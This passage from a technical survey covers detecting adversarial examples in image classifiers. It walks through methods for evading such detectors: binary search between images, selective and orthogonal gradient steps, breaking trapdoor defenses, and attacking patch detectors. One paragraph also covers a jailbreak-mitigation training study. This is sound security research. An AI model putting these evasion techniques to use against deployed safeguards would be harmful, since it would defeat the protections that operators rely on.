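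An attacker who moves an image away from the decision boundary makes it more resistant to noise but increases the number of steps needed to change its class. Moving it closer has the opposite effects. Clean images can pass both tests because only a few directions lead quickly to another class. Random noise rarely points in one of these directions, while an attack that follows the gradient finds one easily.

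Yu and colleagues saw this conflict in an ImageNet experiment. After about 100 steps of an attack designed to withstand noise, the altered images began to pass the noise test. At almost the same point, changing their labels began to take more steps than changing the labels of clean images.

They then attacked both tests with a four-term loss. One term fools the classifier, one keeps the probabilities stable under noise, and the other two favor inputs whose label changes after a single gradient step, one toward a chosen class and the other away from the current one. The table shows the share of PGD attacks caught on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate. The learning rate sets the size of the attacker's steps.

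| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Step count toward a chosen class alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it failed the step-count test more often. The combined detector can catch fewer attacks than one test alone because its thresholds must be more lenient to keep the same false positive rate.

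In the worst case, the combined detector caught 49% of attacks, compared with almost none for feature squeezing. But it also rejected a fifth of clean images and took about five seconds to check each image. When the false positive rate was 10%, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26.4%. However, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, which often visibly distorted the image.

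Yu and colleagues described the two tests as mutually exclusive for an attacker and suggested that their own attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack on the detector. But its failure to minimize four competing terms doesn't show that no suitable image exists.

### Searching between two images

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack could minimize such a complicated loss. They were also suspicious of a large gap between two versions of the attack in the original results. With the same budget, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time using the standard classification loss and more than 32% of the time using the difference between logits. Such a change usually alters the success rate by only a few percentage points.

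The gap came from the attack's code. Standard PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. Yu and colleagues' version used the gradient itself. Under the classification loss, the gradient's size can range from about 1 near a decision boundary to $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, so the attack's steps could shrink to almost nothing.

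The detector counted steps with the same method. If one image's gradient is 1,000 times smaller than another's, it moves 1,000 times less per step, even if both images are equally far from a boundary. The count therefore reflects confidence as well as distance from the boundary. Yu and colleagues said they had left out the sign deliberately, but Tramèr and colleagues thought including it would probably have made the detector stronger.

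Their own attack doesn't need a loss for either test. It first runs 100 steps of standard PGD to find a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, then looks along the straight line between it and the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original image, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the full adversarial example. Every point between them stays within the budget. The line often contains an image far enough into the wrong class to withstand noise but close enough to the boundary to pass the step-count test.

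Trying 1,000 evenly spaced points was slow, because each one required running the detector's own attack, and it sometimes missed the suitable values when their range was very narrow. A binary search solved both problems. Suppose the image at $\alpha = 0.5$ withstands noise but needs too many steps. The search then tries 0.25, which is closer to the original image. If that image needs few steps but is too sensitive to noise, the search tries 0.375, which may pass both tests. If an image fails both, the attacker generates a new $x'$ and starts again.

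With the same budget as in the original evaluation, this search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. An adversarial example can pass both tests, even though they place opposing demands on it.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't test a version of the detector that uses the sign of the gradient or try a feature adversary against the original version. Matching a clean image's logits might not be enough to evade the original, because the step count also depends on how the classifier behaves around the altered image.

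## Fooling classifier and detector together with selective and orthogonal gradient steps

Copying a clean image's logits works against detectors that depend mainly on the logits. For many other detectors, the attacker has to lower the classifier's loss and the detector's score directly, and these attacks often fail for reasons that have little to do with the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attributes many of these failures to how attackers combine the two goals. It proposes two small changes to PGD and uses them to break several published detectors.

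### Two conditions and one weight

When the target is only a classifier, PGD can enforce the perturbation budget by moving pixel values back within it, so the gradient steps only need to make the classifier mislabel the input.

A detector adds the condition $s(x') < \tau$. Moving an image back into the set that the detector accepts would be simple if the score were a linear function of the pixels, but for a neural network that set has a complicated shape and no such shortcut exists. *PAD* (2023) describes the same obstacle in malware detection. Attackers therefore usually minimize a weighted sum within the budget:

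$$L(x', t) + \lambda \, s(x')$$

Here $L(x', t)$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ is the weight on evading the detector. This replacement is guaranteed to work only if the functions are convex (bowl-shaped), and neural networks are not.

A value of $\lambda$ that works early in the search may stop working later. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is $a = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the detector's score is $b = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A small step against $a + \lambda b$ lowers the loss in proportion to $1 - 0.8\lambda$ and the score in proportion to $\lambda - 0.8$, so both fall only if $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the classifier's gradient later grows to $(10, 0)$, the range becomes 8 to 12.5, and no single $\lambda$ lowers both the loss and the score at both points.

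A badly chosen weight $\lambda$ makes the attack satisfy one condition by a wide margin and miss the other, a problem Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. Suppose the detector rejects images that score above 0. With a large $\lambda$, the attack might lower the score to −6 while the correct label still leads by half a logit. With a small $\lambda$, the wrong label might lead by 20 logits while the score is still 3. Both attacks fail, although an image within the perturbation budget may fool both models with a lead of 1 and a score of −1.

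### Selective steps

Selective gradient descent removes the weight. At each step, the attack checks the current label and follows only one gradient:

$$d = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x', t) & \text{if } C(x') \neq t \\ \nabla s(x') & \text{if } C(x') = t \end{cases}$$

The attack then moves the image by $-\alpha d$ and enforces the budget as usual. Once the classifier returns $t$, the attack stops raising the classifier's confidence and tries to fool the detector. If these steps bring the old label back, the attack switches back to the classifier. It never adds the two gradients, so a large one can't outweigh a small one. The function $G$ from the 2017 attacks also switched between the two tasks, but it needed a formula that put both networks' outputs on one scale.

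Under this rule, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score while the label is $t$, even after the image has passed the detector. The image already meets both conditions by then, so the extra steps do no harm, and they give the attacker a safety margin.

Lapid and colleagues, who used the method to test RADAR, published a slightly different rule. It includes the classifier's loss while the predicted label is correct and the detector's loss while the detector flags the image. When both conditions hold, it adds the two losses with equal weight, so the problem of balancing them returns during that part of the search.

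### Orthogonal steps

Selective descent can still undo its own progress. With the gradients $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, a step on the classifier lowers its loss by 1 per unit of step size but raises the detector's score by 0.8. The next step, on the detector, lowers the score by 1 but raises the loss by 0.8. After two steps, the loss and the score have each fallen by only 0.2.

Orthogonal gradient descent first removes the part of the step that affects the other condition. The attacker subtracts some multiple $c$ of $b$ from $a$ so that the result is at right angles to $b$. This requires $(a - cb) \cdot b = 0$, so $c = (a \cdot b)/(b \cdot b)$. The part removed is the projection of $a$ onto $b$:

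$$\text{proj}_b(a) = \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b} \, b$$

The attack then uses

$$d = \begin{cases} a - \text{proj}_b(a) & \text{if } C(x') \neq t \\ b - \text{proj}_a(b) & \text{if } C(x') = t \end{cases}$$

In the example, $a \cdot b = -0.8$ and $b \cdot b = 1$, so the projection is $(0.64, -0.48)$ and the corrected direction is $(0.36, 0.48)$. These are the effects of each kind of step, per unit of step size:

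| Step | Direction $d$ | Classifier's loss | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, on the classifier | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.8 |
| Corrected, on the classifier | (0.36, 0.48) | −0.36 | 0 |
| Plain, on the detector | (−0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | −1 |
| Corrected, on the detector | (0, 0.6) | 0 | −0.36 |

One corrected step of each kind lowers both quantities by 0.36, compared with 0.2 for two plain steps, and the corrected steps are shorter.

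The formula in the paper, which Lapid and colleagues repeat, subtracts $\text{proj}_a(b)$ from $a$. In the usual notation, this would only change the length of $a$. Here it would give $(1.8, 0)$, a longer step in the original direction that raises the detector's score by 1.44. But the accompanying text makes clear that Bryniarski and colleagues intended the corrected direction to be perpendicular to the other gradient.

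The correction is exact only for very small steps, because both gradients change as the image changes. The step must also use the gradient itself, as Bryniarski and colleagues write it, and not just its sign, which PGD usually uses under the L-infinity norm. The signs of $(0.36, 0.48)$ are $(1, 1)$, and a step in that direction would again raise the detector's score, by 0.2.

If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains after the correction and the attack stalls. If they partly align, the correction removes a change that would have helped with both goals. Orthogonal steps are therefore not always better than selective ones.

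### Three detectors that had seemed secure

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two methods on four defenses. The first plants trapdoors in the classifier, the second looks for unusual activity in the classifier, the third for disagreement between two classifiers, and the fourth for disturbed relationships between neighboring pixels.

*DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dense Layer Analysis, which records the activations of all the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers, joins them into one list, and passes it to an "alarm" network trained on clean and adversarial images. On MNIST, alarm networks tested on the attack they had trained on had F1 scores of at least 0.97. On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, and across the evaluation the networks missed an average of 16% of attacks and wrongly flagged 22% of clean images.

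Sperl and colleagues expected the method to catch most future attacks too, but their own results for unfamiliar attacks were weaker. The F1 score for Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, averaged over alarm networks trained on different attacks, was 0.50, about what random flagging would achieve with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

They also ran an adaptive attack, using Carlini and Wagner's loss for attacking a classifier and a detector together. It succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST, with 62% more distortion than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the average L2 distortion rose from 0.14 to 5.06. The attack used the same settings as the one on the unprotected classifier, though, and a harder target may need different ones, so the large rise in distortion may overstate the gain in security.

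*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector. It is based on the assumption that adversarial examples tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where a slight change to the boundary can flip the label. The defender trains a second classifier of the same design behind a layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. The second classifier's decision boundary differs somewhat from the original's. A third network compares the two classifiers' outputs class by class and decides whether the image is adversarial.

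If the original classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.88, the difference of 0.02 suggests a clean image. A difference of 0.6 would be suspicious. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the detector's lowest AUC against any attack in the original evaluation was 0.95.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, adapted methods for finding messages hidden in images to detect adversarial examples. Hidden messages and adversarial perturbations both disturb the regular relationships between neighboring pixels. Liu and colleagues measured these relationships with a set of 686 features called SPAM, or a richer set of 34,671. They also gave more weight to pixels an attack was most likely to change.

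SPAM measures how often one difference between neighboring pixels follows another. In a row of pixels with the values 100, 101, 101, 102 and 102, subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives −1, 0, −1 and 0, so 0 always follows −1. If an attack raises the middle pixel by 1, the differences become −1, −1, 0 and 0, and 0 follows −1 only half the time. SPAM uses sequences of three differences, each between −3 and 3. That gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities, calculated once for horizontal and vertical neighbors and once for diagonal ones.

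The detector then combines many simple linear classifiers. Liu and colleagues argued that an attack on it "cannot be directly performed" because the detector isn't a neural network.

### Making a count differentiable

The features are a more serious obstacle for the attacker. SPAM counts rounded differences, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every count the same, so the gradient is zero.

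Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with a sum that changes smoothly. For example, the ordinary count of how often a difference of $x = 2$ follows a difference of $y = 1$ adds 1 for each such pair. The replacement adds the actual second difference divided by 2, so a difference of exactly 2 still adds 1, but a difference of 2.1 adds 1.05. Because this amount changes with the pixels, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the features. The formula as printed divides by $x$, so it needs a special case for a difference of 0, the most common one in smooth areas.

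They also replaced the combination of linear classifiers with a three-layer neural network trained on the SPAM features. Their experiment shows that a detector built on these features can be easy to evade, but is less direct evidence about the original system. They didn't test the richer feature set because they expected it to add little. They may be right, but an attacker would have to keep many more statistics normal.

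### Results

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the first two detectors on CIFAR-10 with the original researchers' code and trained models, and the steganalysis detector on ImageNet. Each attack had to reach a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows SR@5 and SR@50, the success rates against the whole system when it rejects 5% or 50% of clean images. The budgets of 0.01 and 0.031 correspond to about 2.6 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

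| Detector | Method | Budget 0.01, SR@5 | Budget 0.01, SR@50 | Budget 0.031, SR@5 | Budget 0.031, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
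| Steganalysis (SPAM) | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

For comparison, they put the attack success rates implied by the original evaluations at no more than 13% for Dense Layer Analysis and 9% for the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector at the smaller budget, and at 3% for steganalysis at both budgets. The 13% figure seems too low, because the alarm networks in Dense Layer Analysis missed a larger share of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, even while rejecting over a fifth of clean images.

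SR@50 shows how normal the adversarial images look to a detector that rejects half of all clean images, although such a detector would be useless in practice. If adversarial images scored just like clean ones, half would pass. At the larger budget, all the success rates were above 50%, so most adversarial images looked less suspicious than a typical clean one. The margin was smallest for steganalysis, where the attack had trouble pushing the score below that of the original image and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5.

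Sperl and colleagues reported a distortion of 5.06 for the earlier attack on CIFAR-10. In the new results, every attack succeeded at a 5% false positive rate within a budget of 0.031, which allows an L2 distortion of at most about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Most of the apparent security on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the earlier attack's failure to find small changes.

### No single best method

Selective steps worked much better against Dense Layer Analysis, while orthogonal steps did better against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector. An evaluator who had used only orthogonal steps on Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget would have reported 37% success instead of 83%. It makes sense to run both methods on each image and count the attack as successful if either one works. Bryniarski and colleagues tried only orthogonal steps against steganalysis, because that detector could process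 just one image per second.

Lapid and colleagues found a smaller difference in the experiments they ran before hardening their detectors. Across six network designs and three datasets, selective steps did at least as well as orthogonal ones in 17 of 18 cases, and the two success rates never differed by more than three percentage points.

Both methods can make a detector look more secure than it is. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time against five of the detectors, but only 37% and 40% of the time against the sixth, which used a VGG-16 network. None of the six had been trained on joint attacks, so there is little reason to expect one to be far more secure than the rest. Plain PGD had also left the VGG-16 classifier with 6% accuracy, compared with less than 0.4% for the other five. The attacks were probably less effective because of this network's gradients, and a different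 loss or step size might have worked.

Bryniarski and colleagues warned against using their method blindly. It prevents perturbation waste in the cases they studied, but other methods can too and may suit other detectors better. It also needs a gradient from the detector, which is why attacking the steganalysis detector took extra work.

### Joint attacks since 2022

Later researchers have often tested their detectors against attacks that combine the two goals in other ways. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an attack that follows the classifier's gradient on odd-numbered steps and the detector's on even-numbered ones. This attack needs no weight to balance the two goals, but it uses 10 of its 20 steps on the classifier even if the label is already wrong. It also doesn't remove conflicts between the gradients, so consecutive steps can largely cancel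 out, as in the example with two pixels.

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) attacks its detector in stages because the detector can be a random forest, a collection of decision trees that provides no useful gradient. The attack first fools the classifier. If the detector flags the result, the attack searches for a set of detector inputs that the forest would accept, then tries to alter the image so that it produces those inputs and keeps its wrong label. This removes the need for a gradient from the forest, but the last stage has to meet two goals at once. The paper acknowledges that difficulty and suggests that a Carlini-Wagner loss or an attack designed for random forests might do better.

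The weighted sum also remains in use. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks to reconstruct a classifier's intermediate layers from its last hidden layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. A second score measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed, relative to the change in the hidden features. The paper's adaptive attack adds the detector's loss to the classifier's and tries several weights. This reduces the risk of choosing a bad weight, but the weight still stays fixed during each run.

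Their detector is also hard to attack with gradients because, before combining the two scores, it replaces each with a value based on its rank among clean images. Ranks change in jumps, like the counts in SPAM, and every score beyond the most extreme clean image gets the same value. No choice of weight solves this, so an attacker has to work on the underlying scores or find a smooth substitute for the ranks.

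Using several attacks doesn't help much if they share a poor objective. In the *GraphRectify* evaluation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used four attacks that differ in how they take steps or measure the classifier's error. But all four minimize a joint loss and none switches objectives once the label is wrong, so they can all waste part of the budget.

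## Trapdoors planted in the classifier

Most detectors look for traces that attacks leave by accident, such as odd pixel statistics or an unusual response to noise. A defender who trains the classifier can also try to make attacks leave a known trace. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) trained a deliberate weakness, which they called a trapdoor, into the classifier and expected attack algorithms to find it before any other. They compared it to a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders so that its owner can spot them.

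### How a trapdoor works

The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that it gives a chosen label to any input containing a certain pattern. Here the defender does the tampering. To protect the label "truck", the defender blends a faint pattern into training images of other classes. Each pixel value $x$ inside the pattern becomes

$$(1-\kappa)\,x + \kappa\,\delta$$

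where $\delta$ is the pattern's value at that pixel and $\kappa$ is its strength, 0.1 in the experiments. A pixel value of 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 110. Shan and colleagues used a 6 by 6 square in the bottom right corner when they protected one label, and five scattered 3 by 3 squares per label when they protected all of them.

If $x_\Delta$ is the image with the pattern for label $t$, training minimizes

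$$L(x, y) + \lambda \, L(x_\Delta, t)$$

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second teaches it to label any image containing the pattern as "truck". This creates a shortcut, since a small change to almost any picture produces that label.

After training, the defender runs many images with the pattern through the network and averages their activations just before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature, $S_t$. For a new image that the classifier labels $t$, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's activations $g(x)$ and the signature:

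$$\cos(g(x), S_t) = \frac{g(x) \cdot S_t}{\|g(x)\| \, \|S_t\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector rejects the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the network has three neurons in this layer and the signature for "truck" is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. A clean truck image with activations (4, 3, 0) has a similarity of 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. A cat image that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it "truck" has activations (1, 2, 2), with length 3, so its similarity is 14 / (3 × 5) = 0.93. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the clean truck and rejects the altered cat.

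### The original evidence

Shan and colleagues tested six existing attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of each attack's images. Its lowest AUC was 0.97, and the trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.4 percentage points.

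The detector also withstood the high-confidence attacks that had defeated feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack to 50, LID caught less than 2% of the attack images. The trapdoor detector caught 97% to 100% at every setting from 0 to 100. The researchers suggested that an attack searching for high confidence is more likely to follow the shortcut to its end.

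Their paper also includes a mathematical analysis, but it proves less than is claimed in the abstract. According to the abstract, the proof shows that trapdoors shape attacks so that adversarial images have features similar to those of the trapdoor. The theorem instead shows that an altered image with features similar to those of an image with the trapdoor will probably fool the classifier. A detector needs the converse, that any image that fools the classifier has such features. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and relied on experiments to support that claim.

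Those experiments included several attackers who knew about the defense. One retrained a copy of the model to remove the trapdoor, then made adversarial examples for that copy. These fooled the protected model at most 6.7% of the time. Examples made for the original model, which had no trapdoor, succeeded at most 3% of the time. Shan and colleagues concluded that trapdoors change the model enough to prevent adversarial examples from transferring. However, these attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which makes transfer much harder even between ordinary networks, so the low rates may have little to do with trapdoors.

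An earlier version of the paper describes a more direct test, in which the attacker knew the trapdoor and added the cosine similarity to the Carlini-Wagner loss. On traffic signs, detection fell to 76.6% at a 5% false positive rate, and the average distortion rose to more than six times its previous value. Shan and colleagues took this as evidence that even an attacker who knows the trapdoor gains little.

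### Carlini's two and a half hours

After CCS, a major computer security conference, accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and Shan and colleagues gave him their code. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, began with the same kind of weighted loss that Shan and colleagues had used. His attack maximized the classifier's loss minus 8 times the cosine similarity. With 100 steps and changes of at most 8/255, it lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

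Carlini couldn't explain why the same formula had failed for Shan and colleagues, but the choice of weight may be part of the reason. He found by trial and error that 5 was too small and 10 too large, so an attacker who tried only a few values could easily have missed the range that worked.

His next attack alternated between fooling the classifier and lowering the similarity to the signature, so it needed no weight to balance the two goals. This was an early form of the orthogonal steps that he and others published in 2021. The attack cut the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

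Breaking the defense took Carlini about two and a half hours from first opening the code, which he called typical. He published a recording of the whole session alongside *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020).

Shan and colleagues assumed that the defender could keep the detector secret and replace the trapdoor if it leaked. But an attacker can estimate the signature by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations. If two examples have activations of (1, 2, 4) and (0, 4, 4), their average is (0.5, 3, 4), which has a similarity of 0.995 to the true signature of (0, 3, 4). The estimate is more accurate when the trapdoor is better at attracting ordinary attacks. The attacker can then run the same attack with the estimated signature. Carlini reported that this also broke the defense, but he gave no separate AUC for it.

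He also argued that a detector of this kind can catch at most half of the adversarial examples if an attacker can find two for the same image with activations at right angles and submits one at random. This is true only if the detector's threshold is at least 0.71. A signature halfway between the two directions has a similarity of 0.71 to both, so a detector with a lower threshold could catch both examples, although it might also reject many clean images.

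### The amended defense

Carlini called his result a partial break because he had attacked only the basic version. Before the conference, Shan and colleagues added a section on two attacks they had developed with him and changed the defense in response. The amended detector compares only a random sample of neurons, which can come from several layers instead of one. The defender can also plant several trapdoors for each label.

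The changes helped but didn't make the system secure. On MNIST, an attack that used the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defense and about 40% when the detector compared a random 5% of the neurons. Shan and colleagues described their results as preliminary and acknowledged that the new attacks weakened trapdoors. An attacker can also counter random sampling by lowering the similarity averaged over many random samples of neurons. Carlini didn't analyze the amended version and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

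Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, returned to trapdoors in 2021. They used the public code and a pretrained CIFAR-10 model, and required each attack to reach a randomly chosen wrong label. The detector still worked well against a single-step attack that ignored it, with an AUC of 0.994, but the team's own attacks succeeded almost every time. SR@5 and SR@50 are again the success rates when the detector rejects 5% or 50% of clean images.

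| Method | Budget 0.01, SR@5 | Budget 0.01, SR@50 | Budget 0.031, SR@5 | Budget 0.031, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective steps | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal steps | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |

The accompanying text gives a success rate above 99.9% at a false positive rate of 50%, which contradicts the 92% and 93% in their results table. The more relevant figure, 100% at a false positive rate of 5%, is consistent throughout. They compared it with a 2% success rate from the original evaluation, which presumably describes attacks that ignored the detector, because Shan and colleagues had already reported much higher rates for attacks designed to evade it.

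It is less clear how much of the amended defense these attacks faced. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a detector that ignores a random sample of neurons, so their target apparently included at least part of the amendment. But they don't mention comparing several layers, and the instructions for Shan and colleagues' public code describe random sampling as an option the user has to turn on. The result is therefore strong evidence against trapdoors with one signature per label, but weaker evidence against the full combination of random neurons, several layers and several trapdoors.

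Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the model from one software library to another, which could have introduced errors. So they sent their adversarial images to the original researchers, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

### An easy path leaves the others open

Even a perfect trapdoor wouldn't remove the classifier's other weaknesses. Suppose the distortion limit is 1.7, and an attacker can make the classifier label a cat as a truck with a distortion of 0.1 by using the trapdoor, or 0.3 by another route. An attack that looks for the smallest change will use the trapdoor. An attacker who knows about the detector can penalize similarity to the trapdoor's signature and use the other route, which is still well within the limit.

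These other routes remain because the training objective has only two terms. One rewards correct labels on clean images, and the other rewards the label "truck" on images with the pattern. Neither makes the classifier more accurate on images altered in any other way. Closing the other routes would require a classifier that resists all other small changes, and researchers turned to detection because such a classifier is hard to build.

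Trapdoors may still catch attackers who use standard tools and don't suspect a detector. Honeypots work similarly in network security, where an intruder often can't tell a decoy from a real system. But an attacker who has the classifier can examine it at leisure and test many images before submitting one.

### Later attacks and other honeypots

Attackers can avoid trapdoors without knowing what they are or what their signatures look like. *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (Chaoxiang He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that treats the detector as a black box. The attacker first submits adversarial examples to the protected system and notes which ones the detector flags. The attack then moves an image's features in the classifier toward the average for clean images of the target class and away from those of the flagged examples, while keeping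 them within the normal range for that class. An altered image of a cat whose features match those of an ordinary truck will not resemble any trapdoor, however many the defender has planted. Chaoxiang He and colleagues report that the attack got past several configurations and variants of the defense. This is better evidence that adding more trapdoors doesn't solve the problem than the 2021 gradient attacks provide.

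Trapdoors have also been used to defend text classifiers. A detector called DARCY plants them to catch universal triggers, short sequences of words that make a classifier mislabel almost any text they are added to. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes an attack in which, as with images, the attacker looks for a weakness that the defender didn't plant. The attack repeatedly replaces words in a trigger to find a sequence that still causes mistakes but doesn't match the trapdoors' signatures.

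*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that trapdoor-protected models accurately detect state-of-the-art attacks, but this is true only of attacks that don't try to avoid the trapdoor.

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use the term "honeypot" for a method that aims to make a language model's failures less dangerous, not to lure or detect attackers. Their honeypots are answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that give an attacker little usable help, such as instructions whose steps make no sense. Training discourages both honeypots and truly harmful answers, but teaches the model to prefer a honeypot if it has to produce one or the other. The attack success rate, averaged across four judges, fell in seven of eight combinations of model, defense and attack, and rose in the other from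 47% to 55%. Human raters also found the answers that attackers obtained from one of the models less usable. The method did not consistently help against a stronger attacker who optimized the model's input directly on a large set of harmful answers.

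## Detecting adversarial patches

An attacker who may alter every pixel slightly has many ways around a trapdoor. A patch attacker may instead change one small region of the image, usually a square, in any way, but can't touch the rest. The patch is plainly visible but can pass for a sticker, and the attacker can print it and put it in a real scene without access to the image file.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced printed patches that work on many different images. To make one for a target class $t$, the attacker solves

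$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x, l, r}\left[\log F(A(p, x, l, r))_t\right]$$

Here $A$ applies a transformation $r$, such as a rotation, to the patch $p$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$, and $F(\cdot)_t$ is the probability of class $t$. This is expectation over transformation again, with the scene as the source of randomness. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* shows a banana that a classifier labels "toaster" because of such a patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes other attacks that used stickers to make stop signs read as speed limits and eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. A printed patch also has to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting, so *AdvScene* (2026) tests one fixed patch across many views of the same scene.

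Adversarial patches can be small. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) cites an attack that needs only 2% of an image's pixels. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) found that a 6-by-6-pixel patch could make a classifier give 45% of MNIST digits a chosen wrong label. On average, such a patch worked in 41 positions on each vulnerable digit.

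The attacker can influence the classifier only through the patch, so the patch must outweigh everything else in the picture, and this leaves a local trace. In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) looked at the 200 most active positions in the first layer of an ImageNet classifier. In about 75% of patched images, these positions formed a single cluster, while more than 75% of clean images had more than three clusters. In another test, patches covering 5% of the image cut accuracy from 100% to 14%, and masking the regions the detector located restored it to 86%.

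### Masking and smoothing suspicious regions

Early defenses tried to find and remove the patch so that the classifier could still classify the image. Hayes (2018) used a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss. A patch appears on the map as a dense region of large values, which the defense masks. Hayes reported 63% accuracy on ImageNet under attack with 42-by-42-pixel patches, but the defense caused a 12% drop in accuracy on clean images.

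Naseer and colleagues (2019) relied on the sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels inside a patch. Their method, local gradient smoothing, replaces the image $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x))$$

where $g(x)$ measures the local contrast at each pixel, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $\lambda = 1$, a pixel of 0.8 in an area with a contrast of 0.9 becomes 0.08, while the same pixel in a smooth area with a contrast of 0.1 becomes 0.72.

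In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) roughly reproduced both results with an ordinary attack and then included each defense in the attack. For local gradient smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing step. The masking step has no useful gradient, so they computed gradients as if masking left the image unchanged. The table shows accuracy on attacked ImageNet images.

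| Defense | Attack | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency masking | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Saliency masking | Includes the defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Gradient smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Includes the defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |

These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, so a real attacker would have more freedom. *Jujutsu* (2021) adds that both defenses flag many clean images, because ordinary objects can also have strong contrasts or dominate a saliency map.

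SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues published in 2020, finds the region of an image that most influences its label, pastes that region into clean images, and flags it if the classifier gives them the same label. This should catch a universal patch. But a patch that an attacker optimizes for one image and one position, as McCoyd and colleagues did, may have little effect on other images and could go undetected.

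Han and colleagues tested their clustering detector against an attack that penalized strong activity in the first layer. At the highest penalty, the detection rate fell only to 82.1%, while the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%. They concluded that an attacker can't fool the model and evade detection at the same time. But this attack combined the two goals in a simple weighted sum, an approach that had also failed against trapdoors before a better attack succeeded. Their full detector comes with a proof, so it doesn't depend on whether a better attack could achieve both goals here.

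### Why one mask is enough

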